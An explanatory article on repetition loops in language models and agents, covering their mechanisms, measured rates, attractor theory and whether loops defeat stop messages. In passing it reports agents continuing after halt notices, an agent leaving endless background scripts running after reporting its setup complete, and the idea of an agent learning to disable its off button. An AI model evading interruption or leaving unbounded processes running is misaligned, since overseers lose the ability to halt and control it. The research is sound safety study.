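# Repetition loops in language model agents and whether they block stop signals

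## Agents, repetition loops and the ways to stop them

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. In a repetition loop, the model produces the same words, reasoning or action over and over, and each repetition makes the next one more likely. A loop in a chatbot wastes time and money. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can search files, execute commands or send messages, and a loop in an agent also repeats these actions. People who supervise agents mostly expect to stop them by telling them to stop, but this may not work on a model that is looping.

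*What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, a post on OpenAI's forum by the user lmccall, describes a typical case. The user had asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to recommend a tool for drawing dependency graphs, which map how the parts of a program rely on one another. The model named a tool called Repotoire, tried to name another, and wrote Repotoire again. It repeated the name for more than thirty lines, adding remarks such as "skip duplication", "stop looping", "broken loop again" and "ok stop". Partway through, it named a different tool, Depwire, and described it sensibly for several lines, but it returned to Repotoire under the next heading. *Gemini3 infinite loop* (2025), a bug report, shows Google's Gemini 3 doing something similar as an agent in the code editor Cursor, cycling through "I'll submit", "I'll write", "I'll confirm" and "I'm done" without finishing.

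Between people, those words would end the conversation. They did not work here because of how a model produces text and what ends its output.

### From tokens to steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Its context is all the text it can read at a given moment. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, and adds it to the context. The computation runs again on the longer context, which now includes the model's own output.

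A model's output ends when the software draws the end token, a vocabulary entry that stands for no word. The word "stop" is ordinary text, like "Repotoire", and writing it doesn't end the output. At most, it changes the context in a way that makes the end token more probable at the next draw. One would expect the end token to be very probable after "I'm done", but in Gemini's loop the software evidently kept drawing another "I'll submit" instead.

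A program called a harness turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), the harness queries the model, performs whatever actions the model's answer calls for, and includes the results in its next query, continuing in this way until the task is finished. The model's request to run a tool is a tool call, and a step is one request to the model together with the tool runs that follow it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness appends each tool's output to the earlier text and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) points out that the old prompt is therefore an exact prefix of the new one. The context fills with a record of what the agent has done, including failed attempts and repetitions. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for input and output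 together. As a run approaches this limit, the harness replaces older material with something shorter, which is called compaction.

Anthropic's documentation page *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file. Claude runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the two relevant files, edits one, and reruns the tests, which pass. Then it writes a sentence reporting the fix, and because that output contains no tool call, the harness ends the run. An ordinary run therefore relies on the model to close each output with an end token and to finish the whole job with an output that contains no tool call. Anthropic's software sets no default limit on the number of steps or on spending, so it keeps running tools for as long as the agent requests them.

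Agents therefore normally work in loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) argues that a loop becomes a problem only when it has no effective bound.

### What counts as a loop

The Repotoire answer is a text loop, which is repetition within a single output. An output here includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The copies need not be exact. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a small model that was listing the constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 were all Volans, though still numbered correctly.

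In an action loop, the agent makes the same or equivalent tool calls over successive steps without making progress. Each output may look normal on its own, with a well-formed tool call and an end token in the right place, so the loop is visible only in the sequence. The agent harness OpenClaw includes a detector for such sequences. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* lists the patterns it checks for: the same tool with the same inputs, repeated calls to a tool that does not exist, and a "ping-pong" pattern in which the agent alternates between calls.

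Two models that answer each other can also fall into a loop, since each one's output is the other's input. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) started such exchanges from a variety of seed sentences, with no instructions and no shared memory, and found that many became repetitive after some steps and stayed so. The repetition need not be word for word. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for twenty turns and found that a model talking to a copy of itself tends to end up in its own characteristic style, whatever the topic. They also cite Anthropic's observation that more than 90% of conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols.

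Repetition is often correct. Tables repeat separators, songs repeat refrains, and an agent waiting for a server to start has good reason to repeat the same check every minute. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) includes refrains, repeated labels and exact copying in its test prompts because a method that simply forbids repeated phrases spoils those texts too. For tool calls, it makes sense to compare results as well as requests. OpenClaw's detector treats the same call repeatedly returning the same result as a lack of progress. For shell commands, it ignores details that differ on every run, such as running time and process number. One of its guards never aborts a run while results are changing. This criterion is still only approximate, because a server that is booting may return the same answer twenty times before it returns a different one.

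*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes experiments on agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord, including some borderline cases of repetition loops. One agent, Ash, was asked to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It checked at lengthening intervals for about three minutes, declared the files stable and quit, as it should have. Later the experimenters told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. The two continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The exchange had no designated end, but it was hardly a repetition loop in the sense used here, because the content kept changing and the agents ended up designing a protocol for coordinating their work. This second experiment grew out of a false alarm. The agents' owner had seen them answering back and forth, panicked and taken one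 of them down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

### How a stop can arrive

The most natural way to stop an agent is a stop message, an instruction to stop that is placed in the model's context. (A correction message works the same way but is an instruction to change course.) The harness can deliver the message, but whether it works depends entirely on which tokens the model produces next. The model has to produce something different from what it would have produced without the message, such as a closing report instead of another tool call.

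Harnesses of the kind described above add new text when they build the next request to the model, so a message has to wait for the current request to finish. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a correction that the user types while tools are running reaches the model once those tool calls finish, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Kiro's *Queue steering* describes two settings for the coding agent Kiro, one that inserts the message at the next safe point and one that holds it until the agent has finished its whole turn. An action loop passes through such points constantly, but a text loop does not because all of the repetition happens inside a single output. While a text loop lasts, the stop message is most likely in a queue outside the context, so the model's failure to obey it is not evidence of disobedience.

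Limits on generation differ in how much they depend on the model. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists reasons an output can end, including a natural finish, a stop string, a token cap and a full context window. A natural finish depends entirely on the model. A stop string is a phrase that the developer registers in advance, and the serving software cuts the output as soon as the model writes it. If the developer had registered "ok stop", the Repotoire answer would have ended at that line. A token cap or a full context window ends the output when the token count reaches a limit, whatever the model writes.

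All of these end an output, but not necessarily the run, and what happens next depends on the harness. When an answer hits the token cap, Anthropic's sample code for long answers returns the unfinished text to the model and asks it to continue, for up to three attempts. This is reasonable for a long essay, but after a text loop it would give the model its own repetitions and ask for more. In the conversations between two models in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, a cap of 50 tokens cut sentences short, and the repetition carried over into the next output.

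An external stop is a halt that the harness, the operating system or the provider imposes regardless of what the model outputs. Pressing Esc in Claude Code, for example, cancels the running tool call and leaves Claude waiting for an instruction. Caps on steps or spending are also external stops, since the harness does the counting; Joshi uses a limit of about 100 steps. External stops can still fail for engineering reasons. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that cancellations and timeouts in agent frameworks can leave work running. Users can also combine an external stop with a message to the model. In Kiro, cancelling while a message is waiting halts the current operation and then sends the message as a new prompt, which avoids the timing problem.

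### Two meanings of interruptibility

Interruptibility has a narrower meaning in the theory of learning agents than in everyday use. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Learning from these episodes gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, which nobody intended. An agent might learn to disable its off button for the same reason.

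Their formal treatment begins with a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action a after a history h. A trigger I(h), between 0 and 1, expresses whether the situation calls for an interruption, and a separate policy σ specifies what the agent does when interrupted, for instance standing still. The agent then acts according to

P(a | h) = θ·I(h)·σ(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

where θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often interruptions take hold, so that the agent can still explore. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every σ, some schedule exists on which θ rises towards 1 and π still learns the task properly. "Properly" means that if one took the agent after its interrupted history and never interrupted it again, its expected reward would approach that of the best possible policy continuing from the same point. Such an agent learns neither to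 avoid interruptions nor to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the standard algorithm Q-learning has this property under the usual conditions, because it updates its estimates using the best next action available, whatever the agent was forced to do. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that the agent really took, forced or not, and so it learns to steer around interruptions. A small change to its update rule repairs this.

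In that framework, the button works by definition, and the open question is what the agent learns when someone presses it. A looping language model, however, usually isn't learning during the run, and it can continue despite a stop signal without any motive to resist it. The relevant property is therefore operational interruptibility, the degree to which someone can halt or redirect a running agent in time. This is closer to what lawmakers have in mind. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a button resolves little, because someone must also have the authority to press it and the evidence to justify doing so, and because a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

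Whether a loop blocks a stop message can be split into three questions: does the model read the message, does the message change its next action, and do the effects in the world stop? *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that measures the first two separately. An agent checks the health of a server, and after its first or second command it receives a halt notice, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The agent counts as having stopped only if it runs no further commands, and the experiment separately records whether its final message mentions the halt. A mention is good evidence that the model read the notice, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

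Ash, the agent from *Agents of Chaos*, illustrates both of the later gaps. Under pressure from an angry researcher, it announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it replied again whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute itself. Another time, Ash was asked to update a timestamp in a file and watch the file for staleness. It started two background scripts with no end condition, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. Even if Ash had then obeyed a stop message, the scripts would have kept running because they ran without the model.

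Ash was not in a repetition loop on either occasion. In some tests, agents that are not looping also continue after a stop message. A looping agent that continues is therefore evidence about the effect of loops only if the same model would have stopped when given the same message at the same point without the earlier repetitions.

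## How a repetition loop starts and sustains itself

Researchers were studying loops in generated text before language model agents were common. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared methods of decoding, the step that chooses tokens using a model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Both methods led to repetitive and generic text, which is surprising because they follow the model's probabilities most closely. In one example, beam search entered a loop and never left it. Drawing tokens at random from the full set of probabilities had a different fault, as in one sample that contained an invented word, "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird.

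The loops were puzzling because people rarely repeat sentences back to back. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) report that consecutive repeated sentences make up 0.02% of Wikitext-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles used to train and test models.

### Loops in a model that sees only one word

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, simplified the problem by assuming that a model predicts each word from the previous word alone. Text generation then becomes a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. A matrix B holds the probabilities, with B_ij the probability that word j follows word i, and the end token is left out. The i-th diagonal entry of B^k is the probability of being back at word i after k steps. A repetition requires going round twice, so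 their measure of repetition uses B^(2k):

R = Σ_k tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, n is the size of the vocabulary, and ζ is the share of entries in B that are nonzero, so ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Greedy decoding allows exactly one successor per word, so ζn = 1 and the sum can grow without limit.

The analysis also points to a cause in language itself. Many different words are likely to be followed by the same word, so generated text easily returns to that word. Fu and colleagues call such words high-inflow words. They tested the idea by merging high-inflow pairs into single vocabulary entries, which reduced repetition in translation and language modelling. A higher probability for the end token also lowers their upper bound on R.

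The paper extends the result to real models by assuming that the rest of the context changes the word-to-word probabilities only by small random amounts. This is reasonable for ordinary text but not for a loop. In a Markov chain, the fiftieth copy of a sentence is exactly as probable as the second, whereas in a real language model the probability of the fiftieth copy also depends on the 49 before it.

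### Each copy makes the next more likely

Xu and colleagues measured how those earlier copies affect the model's prediction of the next one. They trained a model with 750 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of a model's size) on Wikitext-103. They put the same sentence into its context up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability the model gave each token in the next copy. They used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words.

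Xu and colleagues repeated sentences in a model's context and found that after a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. For instance, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off, which the researchers call the self-reinforcement effect. They set the number of copies themselves and kept the sentence the same, so the finding is causal. Even random strings showed the effect, but ordinary sentences, which were more probable to begin with, rose faster and higher. Greedy decoding is therefore prone to loops, because it writes sentences that the model gives a high probability.

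Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and to 200 copies. They report log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the token that continues the loop. This scale can show a rise where a plot of probabilities looks flat. The median token's log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies, then mostly rose slowly, ending between 6 and 18 depending on the model. The combined probability of all other tokens is about a quarter of one percent at 6 and about 15 in a billion at 18.

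Chen and Wang also work out what this means for the length of a loop. Let Q_j be the probability that the model completes one more copy when the context already holds j copies. The probability that a loop with k copies lasts for at least m more is

Q_k · Q_(k+1) · … · Q_(k+m−1)

If Q, the chance that the loop produces another copy, stays at 0.9, as it could in a Markov chain, the loop continues for nine more copies on average and has about a 0.5% chance of lasting for fifty. If the chance of escape instead starts at 10% and halves with every copy, about 81% of loops would go on forever if nothing outside the model ended them. With random draws from the full distribution, an endless loop is possible if and only if the escape chances 1 − Q_j add up to a finite total.

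The origin of this tendency is less clear. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between looping and the amount of repetition in the training data. When they dropped the model's attention to repeated words during training, looping fell considerably. They argue that several earlier remedies worked for the same reason. The low figure for Wikitext-103 is compatible with their account, since a text can contain many repeated phrases without having the same sentence twice in a row.

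### How reasoning models get into loops

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not how it starts. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied what precedes loops in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They counted an output as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (roughly, 30 words in a row) at least 20 times. When they tried a looser criterion of 10-grams with ten occurrences, nearly all of the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the model needed repeatedly.

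The test problems came from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, every reasoning model tested looped on some of the problems, and looping declined as the temperature rose. Among Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. The OpenThinker3 models were students trained on the output of a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. The teacher looped in 4% of its answers, the 7-billion-parameter student in 10% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student in 30%.

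A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. Consistent with this, the smallest student looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it, and got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text", much as Gemini 3 did with "I'm done".

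These comparisons are correlational, and they don't explain how a learning error turns into a loop. Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms. For the first, suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher restates a known fact with probability p and takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p. Restating is easy to learn. The correct step is different in each problem, and the student cannot tell which of n candidate steps applies. Write q₀ for the probability that the student gives to restating and q₁ to q_n for the candidates. If the n cases are equally common, the average training loss is

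loss = −p·log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)·(log q₁ + … + log q_n)

A loss of this form is lowest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm. The student therefore learns q₀ = p and gives (1 − p)/n to each of the n candidate steps (the paper's Proposition 3.1).

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher moves forward 70% of the time. The student also gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7, but splits it across five candidate steps at 0.14 each, while restating gets 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most likely single option, so the student restates. This leaves it at the same point in the proof, where greedy decoding picks the restatement again. Three candidate steps would be enough, since each would get about 0.23, which is still below 0.3.

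One test of the mechanism used a small model trained from scratch on walks through a graph. A start node leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. At each node, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained model often shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in about 5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would reach it in 20%. Shortening the branches made the right one easier to learn, and the looping almost disappeared. In this artificial setting, the difficulty of the choice therefore causes the loops.

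Something similar happened on a real AIME problem, which involves pairing twelve letters into six alphabetically sorted words. The 1.5-billion-parameter student kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and had both models continue greedily from there. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They also drew 50 random continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check them for one of the insights the solution needs. GPT-5 found one in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's.

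The second mechanism is a small, persistent error in the model's probabilities, and it does not require a hard choice. In another version of the graph task, the training walks picked all five branches equally often and went back to the start after a wrong one. The trained model's probabilities were close to the correct 0.2 but slightly uneven, and the unevenness persisted from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding therefore returned to the same one or two branches. Copying earlier choices would not fully explain this, because the second most probable branch also stayed the same in about 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it. When the training walks favoured branches they had not yet visited, greedy looping stopped entirely.

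In the corresponding AIME example, the student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, several times. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a related pattern in failed attempts at the 2025 contest, in which the model repeatedly returned to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. With greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of the failed attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 52% of those by a 7-billion-parameter model. Sampling from the most probable tokens lowered these figures to 48% and 38%.

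The student eventually got past the contradiction but then ended in a verbatim loop while listing sums of digits. When Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher the student's text up to that point, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop, although the teacher had recovered every time from the earlier contradiction. In random draws, the teacher still made progress in 34 of 50 cases, compared with 10 for the student. This is only one trace, but it suggests that the text of a loop can keep a model looping even if that model would probably not have produced the loop itself.

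Pipis and colleagues argue that self-reinforcement makes any such loop harder to leave. They produced it in the graph task by replacing one training walk in a thousand with one that went back and forth endlessly between the start and the junction. This barely affected the model early in a walk. But after the model had jumped back a few times, the probability of jumping back again rose towards 1 in most walks, whereas it stayed roughly constant in a model trained without the endless walks. A few highly repetitive documents in the training data of a large model might have the same effect.

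### How often it happens

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, with 100 tasks of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method). The others are Tower of Hanoi, path planning, logical paradoxes and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The benchmark separates numerical loops, in which a pattern of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table gives a selection of the measured rates, at a temperature of 0.6 for the open models and at the provider's default settings for the last three, which are closed.

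| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 (thinking) | 15.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

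Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Statement loops do become rarer with size within both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, which resolves much of the disagreement. Numerical loops don't follow this pattern and even become more common with size in Qwen3, so the decline in statement loops doesn't show in the combined rate.

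The numerical rates are also uncertain because a correct answer can count as a loop. One of the published example tasks asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer contains 700 zeros in a row. Duan and colleagues say they capped the precision at 500 digits to prevent this, but the example exceeds the cap. It is unclear how many tasks have this problem.

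The rates were much lower on ordinary benchmarks. At the same settings, no model looped on more than 10% of AIME 2025 problems, and almost none of the closed models looped at all. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. The available rates for models released in 2026 are mainly for open models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 at the default settings by requesting long factual lists, and detected loops in 46 of 384 answers. All 46 came from reworded versions of prompts already known to cause loops. Requests for the US states and the chemical elements produced no loops in 128 attempts. The smallest model looped least.

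Measured rates also depend on the detector. In the same work, one detector found 181 loops in 400 answers by Qwen3.5-4B, and another found 74 in the same answers. Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B never looped when asked for prose but looped in 21% of its answers when asked for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON, a standard data format. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its answers when asked for prose and 16% when asked for structured output. Agents may be more prone to loops than chatbots because tool calls are structured text.

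### What changes inside the model

Duan and colleagues examined two open models more closely, the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3-8B. When a verbatim loop begins, the entropy of the next token drops abruptly. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, and a value near zero means that the next token is almost certain. Duan and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer of processing. The hidden states for the same word, such as a "But" that opens a sentence, were almost identical from one cycle to the next after enough cycles.

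A simple classifier could tell looping from normal hidden states with over 99% accuracy. Hidden states becoming nearly identical is a good sign that a loop is under way, but the measurements don't show that this sustains the loop, because nearly identical text tends to produce nearly identical hidden states whatever keeps the loop going.

Duan and colleagues explain the persistence of loops through attention, the mechanism by which a model gives different weights to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They found that the weights were concentrated on the first few tokens of the context and on the most recent ones. During a loop, the most recent tokens are all repetition, so the model gives more and more weight to its own repeated text, which makes another copy more probable. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because they measured attention without altering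 it. If they are right, instructions in the middle of a long context would have little influence during a loop, while a new message would at least start out among the heavily weighted recent tokens.

Outputs often began to repeat their content before they repeated verbatim. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping outputs into 200 groups by their hidden states, so that sentences with similar content tended to share a group. The outputs were already cycling through the same few groups while the wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became more frequent and drew more attention shortly before the loop. In its work on the letter-pairing problem, the student similarly rephrased the same fact several times before the exact repetition began.

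This delay makes an early warning possible, at least for statement loops. The classifier gives each sentence i a score x_i, which is higher the more its hidden states resemble those of a loop. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, then adds up the scores:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

The reference value r is the average score in outputs without loops. If the score exceeds r by 0.5 in each of four consecutive sentences, S rises from 0 to 2. Low scores reduce S, but it cannot fall below zero. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

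Across eight models, the alarm went off before 64% to 76% of the loops, but also in 24% to 34% of the outputs that never looped. On average, it came 37 to 51 sentences before the loop, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. Qwen3-8B fell into statement loops on about 10% of the LoopBench tasks. The alarm went off before 64% of those loops and in 30% of the outputs that didn't loop, so 1,000 such tasks would produce about 64 correct alarms and 270 false ones. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check, but probably not if it ends the run.

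### Attention heads and neurons

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that do the copying. A model's attention is divided among many heads, each with its own weights. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "I love oranges. I love", it attends to "oranges", which makes that word more probable. Induction heads are useful when a model has to reuse a name or continue a pattern. According to Chen and Wang, whose own experiments measured only the probabilities, researchers usually attribute the self-reinforcement effect to these heads.

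In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four small models and identified the neurons (individual units between the attention steps) whose activity increased most once repetition began. They then set these neurons to zero in new texts from the point where repetition started. This removed up to 25% of the repetitions, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than switching off random neurons did. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the problem to repetition neurons and leave the other 70% unexplained.

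Hiraoka and Inui also did the reverse, raising the activity of the same neurons in texts without repetition. This made more of the texts repetitive. In a typical example, the model finished its sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. Raising the activity of random neurons also caused many repetitions, though fewer, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model. Both experiments provide causal evidence. Hiraoka and Inui also compared the layers where repetition neurons and induction heads occur, but this evidence is correlational, and the layers clearly matched in only one of the three models, and only partly there.

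Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, questioned whether repetition loops have a single mechanism. They got Pythia, a family of small research models, to produce the same repeated text in two ways. In one condition, the model fell into the loop by itself while continuing an ordinary sentence, and its confidence was high from the start. In the other, the prompt already contained the passage twice and the model continued the pattern, with confidence that began low and rose quickly.

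The attention heads also behaved differently in the two conditions. Some heads favoured repetition in both, but in the spontaneous loops they peaked only after about two cycles, when the context had come to resemble the prompt with the ready-made pattern. Other heads were active in only one condition. In the spontaneous loops, many heads each contributed a little. When the prompt supplied the pattern, a few heads counteracted the repetition, more strongly with each cycle. Mahaut and Franzon inferred this from what each head's output would predict on its own. They did not switch heads off, so the evidence on heads is correlational.

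Experiments on Gemma 4 suggest there is no single loop circuit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* permanently changed selected components, which reduced loops on held-out prompts from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. The edits involved two neurons in the smallest model and 1,062 in the largest. In the smallest model, editing a single neuron stopped every loop on the prompts used to choose it, but only reduced loops from 6 to 4 on new prompts. Setting the three most suspect neurons to zero had also left some loops, apparently because other neurons could sustain them.

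In longer outputs, even with verbatim loops mostly suppressed, the two larger models often wrote thousands of tokens correcting themselves about one uncertain fact. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* calls this doom looping. The largest model kept returning to the title of one episode of *The Wire*. It wrote "I am looping", wrote that it would now list the titles correctly, and went back to the same episode. It probably had not learned the title, and an edit against repetition does not supply missing facts.

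## Loops as attractors, and what it takes to leave one

Researchers often describe repetition loops as attractors, a term from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that apply the same rule over and over. A system in an attractor stays there and returns after a small disturbance. A stop message is such a disturbance, so if the description is accurate, an agent may resume its loop after receiving one.

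### States, cycles and basins

A dynamical system has a state, which is everything that affects what happens next, and an update rule, which turns each state into the following one. For a model that rereads its own output, the state is the context. The update rule generates one token and adds it to the context, dropping the oldest token if the context is full.

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. If the context consists only of the word "the" and the model writes another "the", the update leaves the context as it was. A cycle is a series of states that leads back to its start. A twelve-token sentence that repeats forever is a cycle of twelve steps, or a fixed point if each step is a whole sentence. The basin of attraction of a fixed point or cycle is the set of starting states from which the system ends up there. A fixed point or cycle is an attractor only if its basin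 includes the states close to it. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point that is not an attractor, because the slightest touch topples it.

In these terms, an interruption is a perturbation, a change to the state from outside. A stop message adds text to the context and leaves the rest unchanged. Clearing the context replaces the whole state. An external stop instead ends the updating, so the state no longer matters.

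All of this applies literally to a model that uses greedy decoding and reads only the last w tokens. A vocabulary of V tokens allows only finitely many full contexts, V^w, so a model that never writes an end token must eventually return to an earlier context, and from then on its output repeats. We can't predict from this count when the repetition will start, because a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens allow 10^5000 contexts.

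### A loop that provably never ends

*Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2025) gives a way to recognise an endless loop from a finite stretch of output. It considers a model with a context window of w tokens and greedy decoding (temperature zero). The model's output begins with b tokens of any kind and then repeats a sequence of c tokens. The paper's theorem is that the loop never ends if and only if the output is still repeating that sequence when it reaches b + c + w tokens.

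For example, suppose the window holds six tokens and the output is two stray tokens followed by A B C A B C A B C. The stray tokens, one cycle and a full window make 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 tokens. The window contains A B C A B C after the eighth token and again after the eleventh. The window determines the scores, and at temperature zero the scores determine the next token. The model must therefore write A again, as it did after the eighth token. B and C follow for the same reason, and the cycle repeats without end. The end token never appears because it isn't part of the cycle. The other half of the theorem holds because a loop that never ends is still running at eleven tokens.

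By that point the user's prompt has left the window too. Hammouri and colleagues show that if someone entered any stretch of the cycle long enough to fill the window as a prompt, the model would continue the loop from the first token. The user's original request, including any instruction about when to stop, no longer affects the output.

Real models can meet the condition. In base models, which have had no training in following instructions, repetitive prompts led straight to cycles that outlasted the window. Chat models learn to finish their answers and are less likely to get there by chance, although Hammouri and colleagues first came across the problem when a document-retrieval system received nonsensical questions. (They also built prompts that cause it on purpose.)

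The theorem proves that a cycle exists, but not that the cycle is an attractor, because it only covers a loop that nobody disturbs. Once a stop message enters the window, the window no longer contains only the cycle, and the proof doesn't apply. The model may write something else, or it may go back to the loop. If it goes back, the message drops out of the window after at most w more tokens. The model is then back in one of its earlier states, and the message has no further effect.

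A deployed agent also violates most of the theorem's assumptions, so "attractor" is an analogy for such systems. Many services end the output when the window is full instead of dropping the oldest tokens. The prompt and output together then never exceed w tokens, so the output cannot reach the length the theorem requires. Until then, the context grows with each token, so no state occurs twice, even if the recent text repeats. In an action loop, the harness adds a tool result at every step, and compaction occasionally rewrites the older part of the context.

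Random sampling also changes the result. If the software samples from the full set of probabilities, every token, including the end token, has some chance at every step. A fixed-size window allows only finitely many contexts, so the chance of an end token has a minimum above zero. The output therefore ends eventually with probability 1, but at the lowest escape rates that Chen and Wang measured, an agent's budget would run out first.

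### Two paraphrases that take turns

A loop can also form when the earlier copies are not in the context. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text over 15 rounds, showing the model only the latest version each time. If P is the model's paraphrasing and T_n is the text after n rounds, then T_(n+1) = P(T_n). In each round, they generated ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6 and used the most probable one as the next input, which makes the process close to deterministic.

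The texts mostly alternated between two versions, even though a sentence can be rephrased in many ways. For example, GPT-4o-mini was given a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. In the seventh round, it called the filibuster a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating the minority". In the eighth, it changed this to a "protection" against "overpowering the minority". In the ninth, it went back to "safeguard", in almost the same sentence as in the seventh.

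Wang and colleagues measured the pattern by comparing each version with the one two rounds before:

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2))

where d is the edit distance, scaled so that 0 means identical texts. A perfect two-step cycle gives τ = 1. On English sentences, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B among the models with published individual scores, with GPT-4o at 0.81. These averages include the early rounds, before the cycle has formed.

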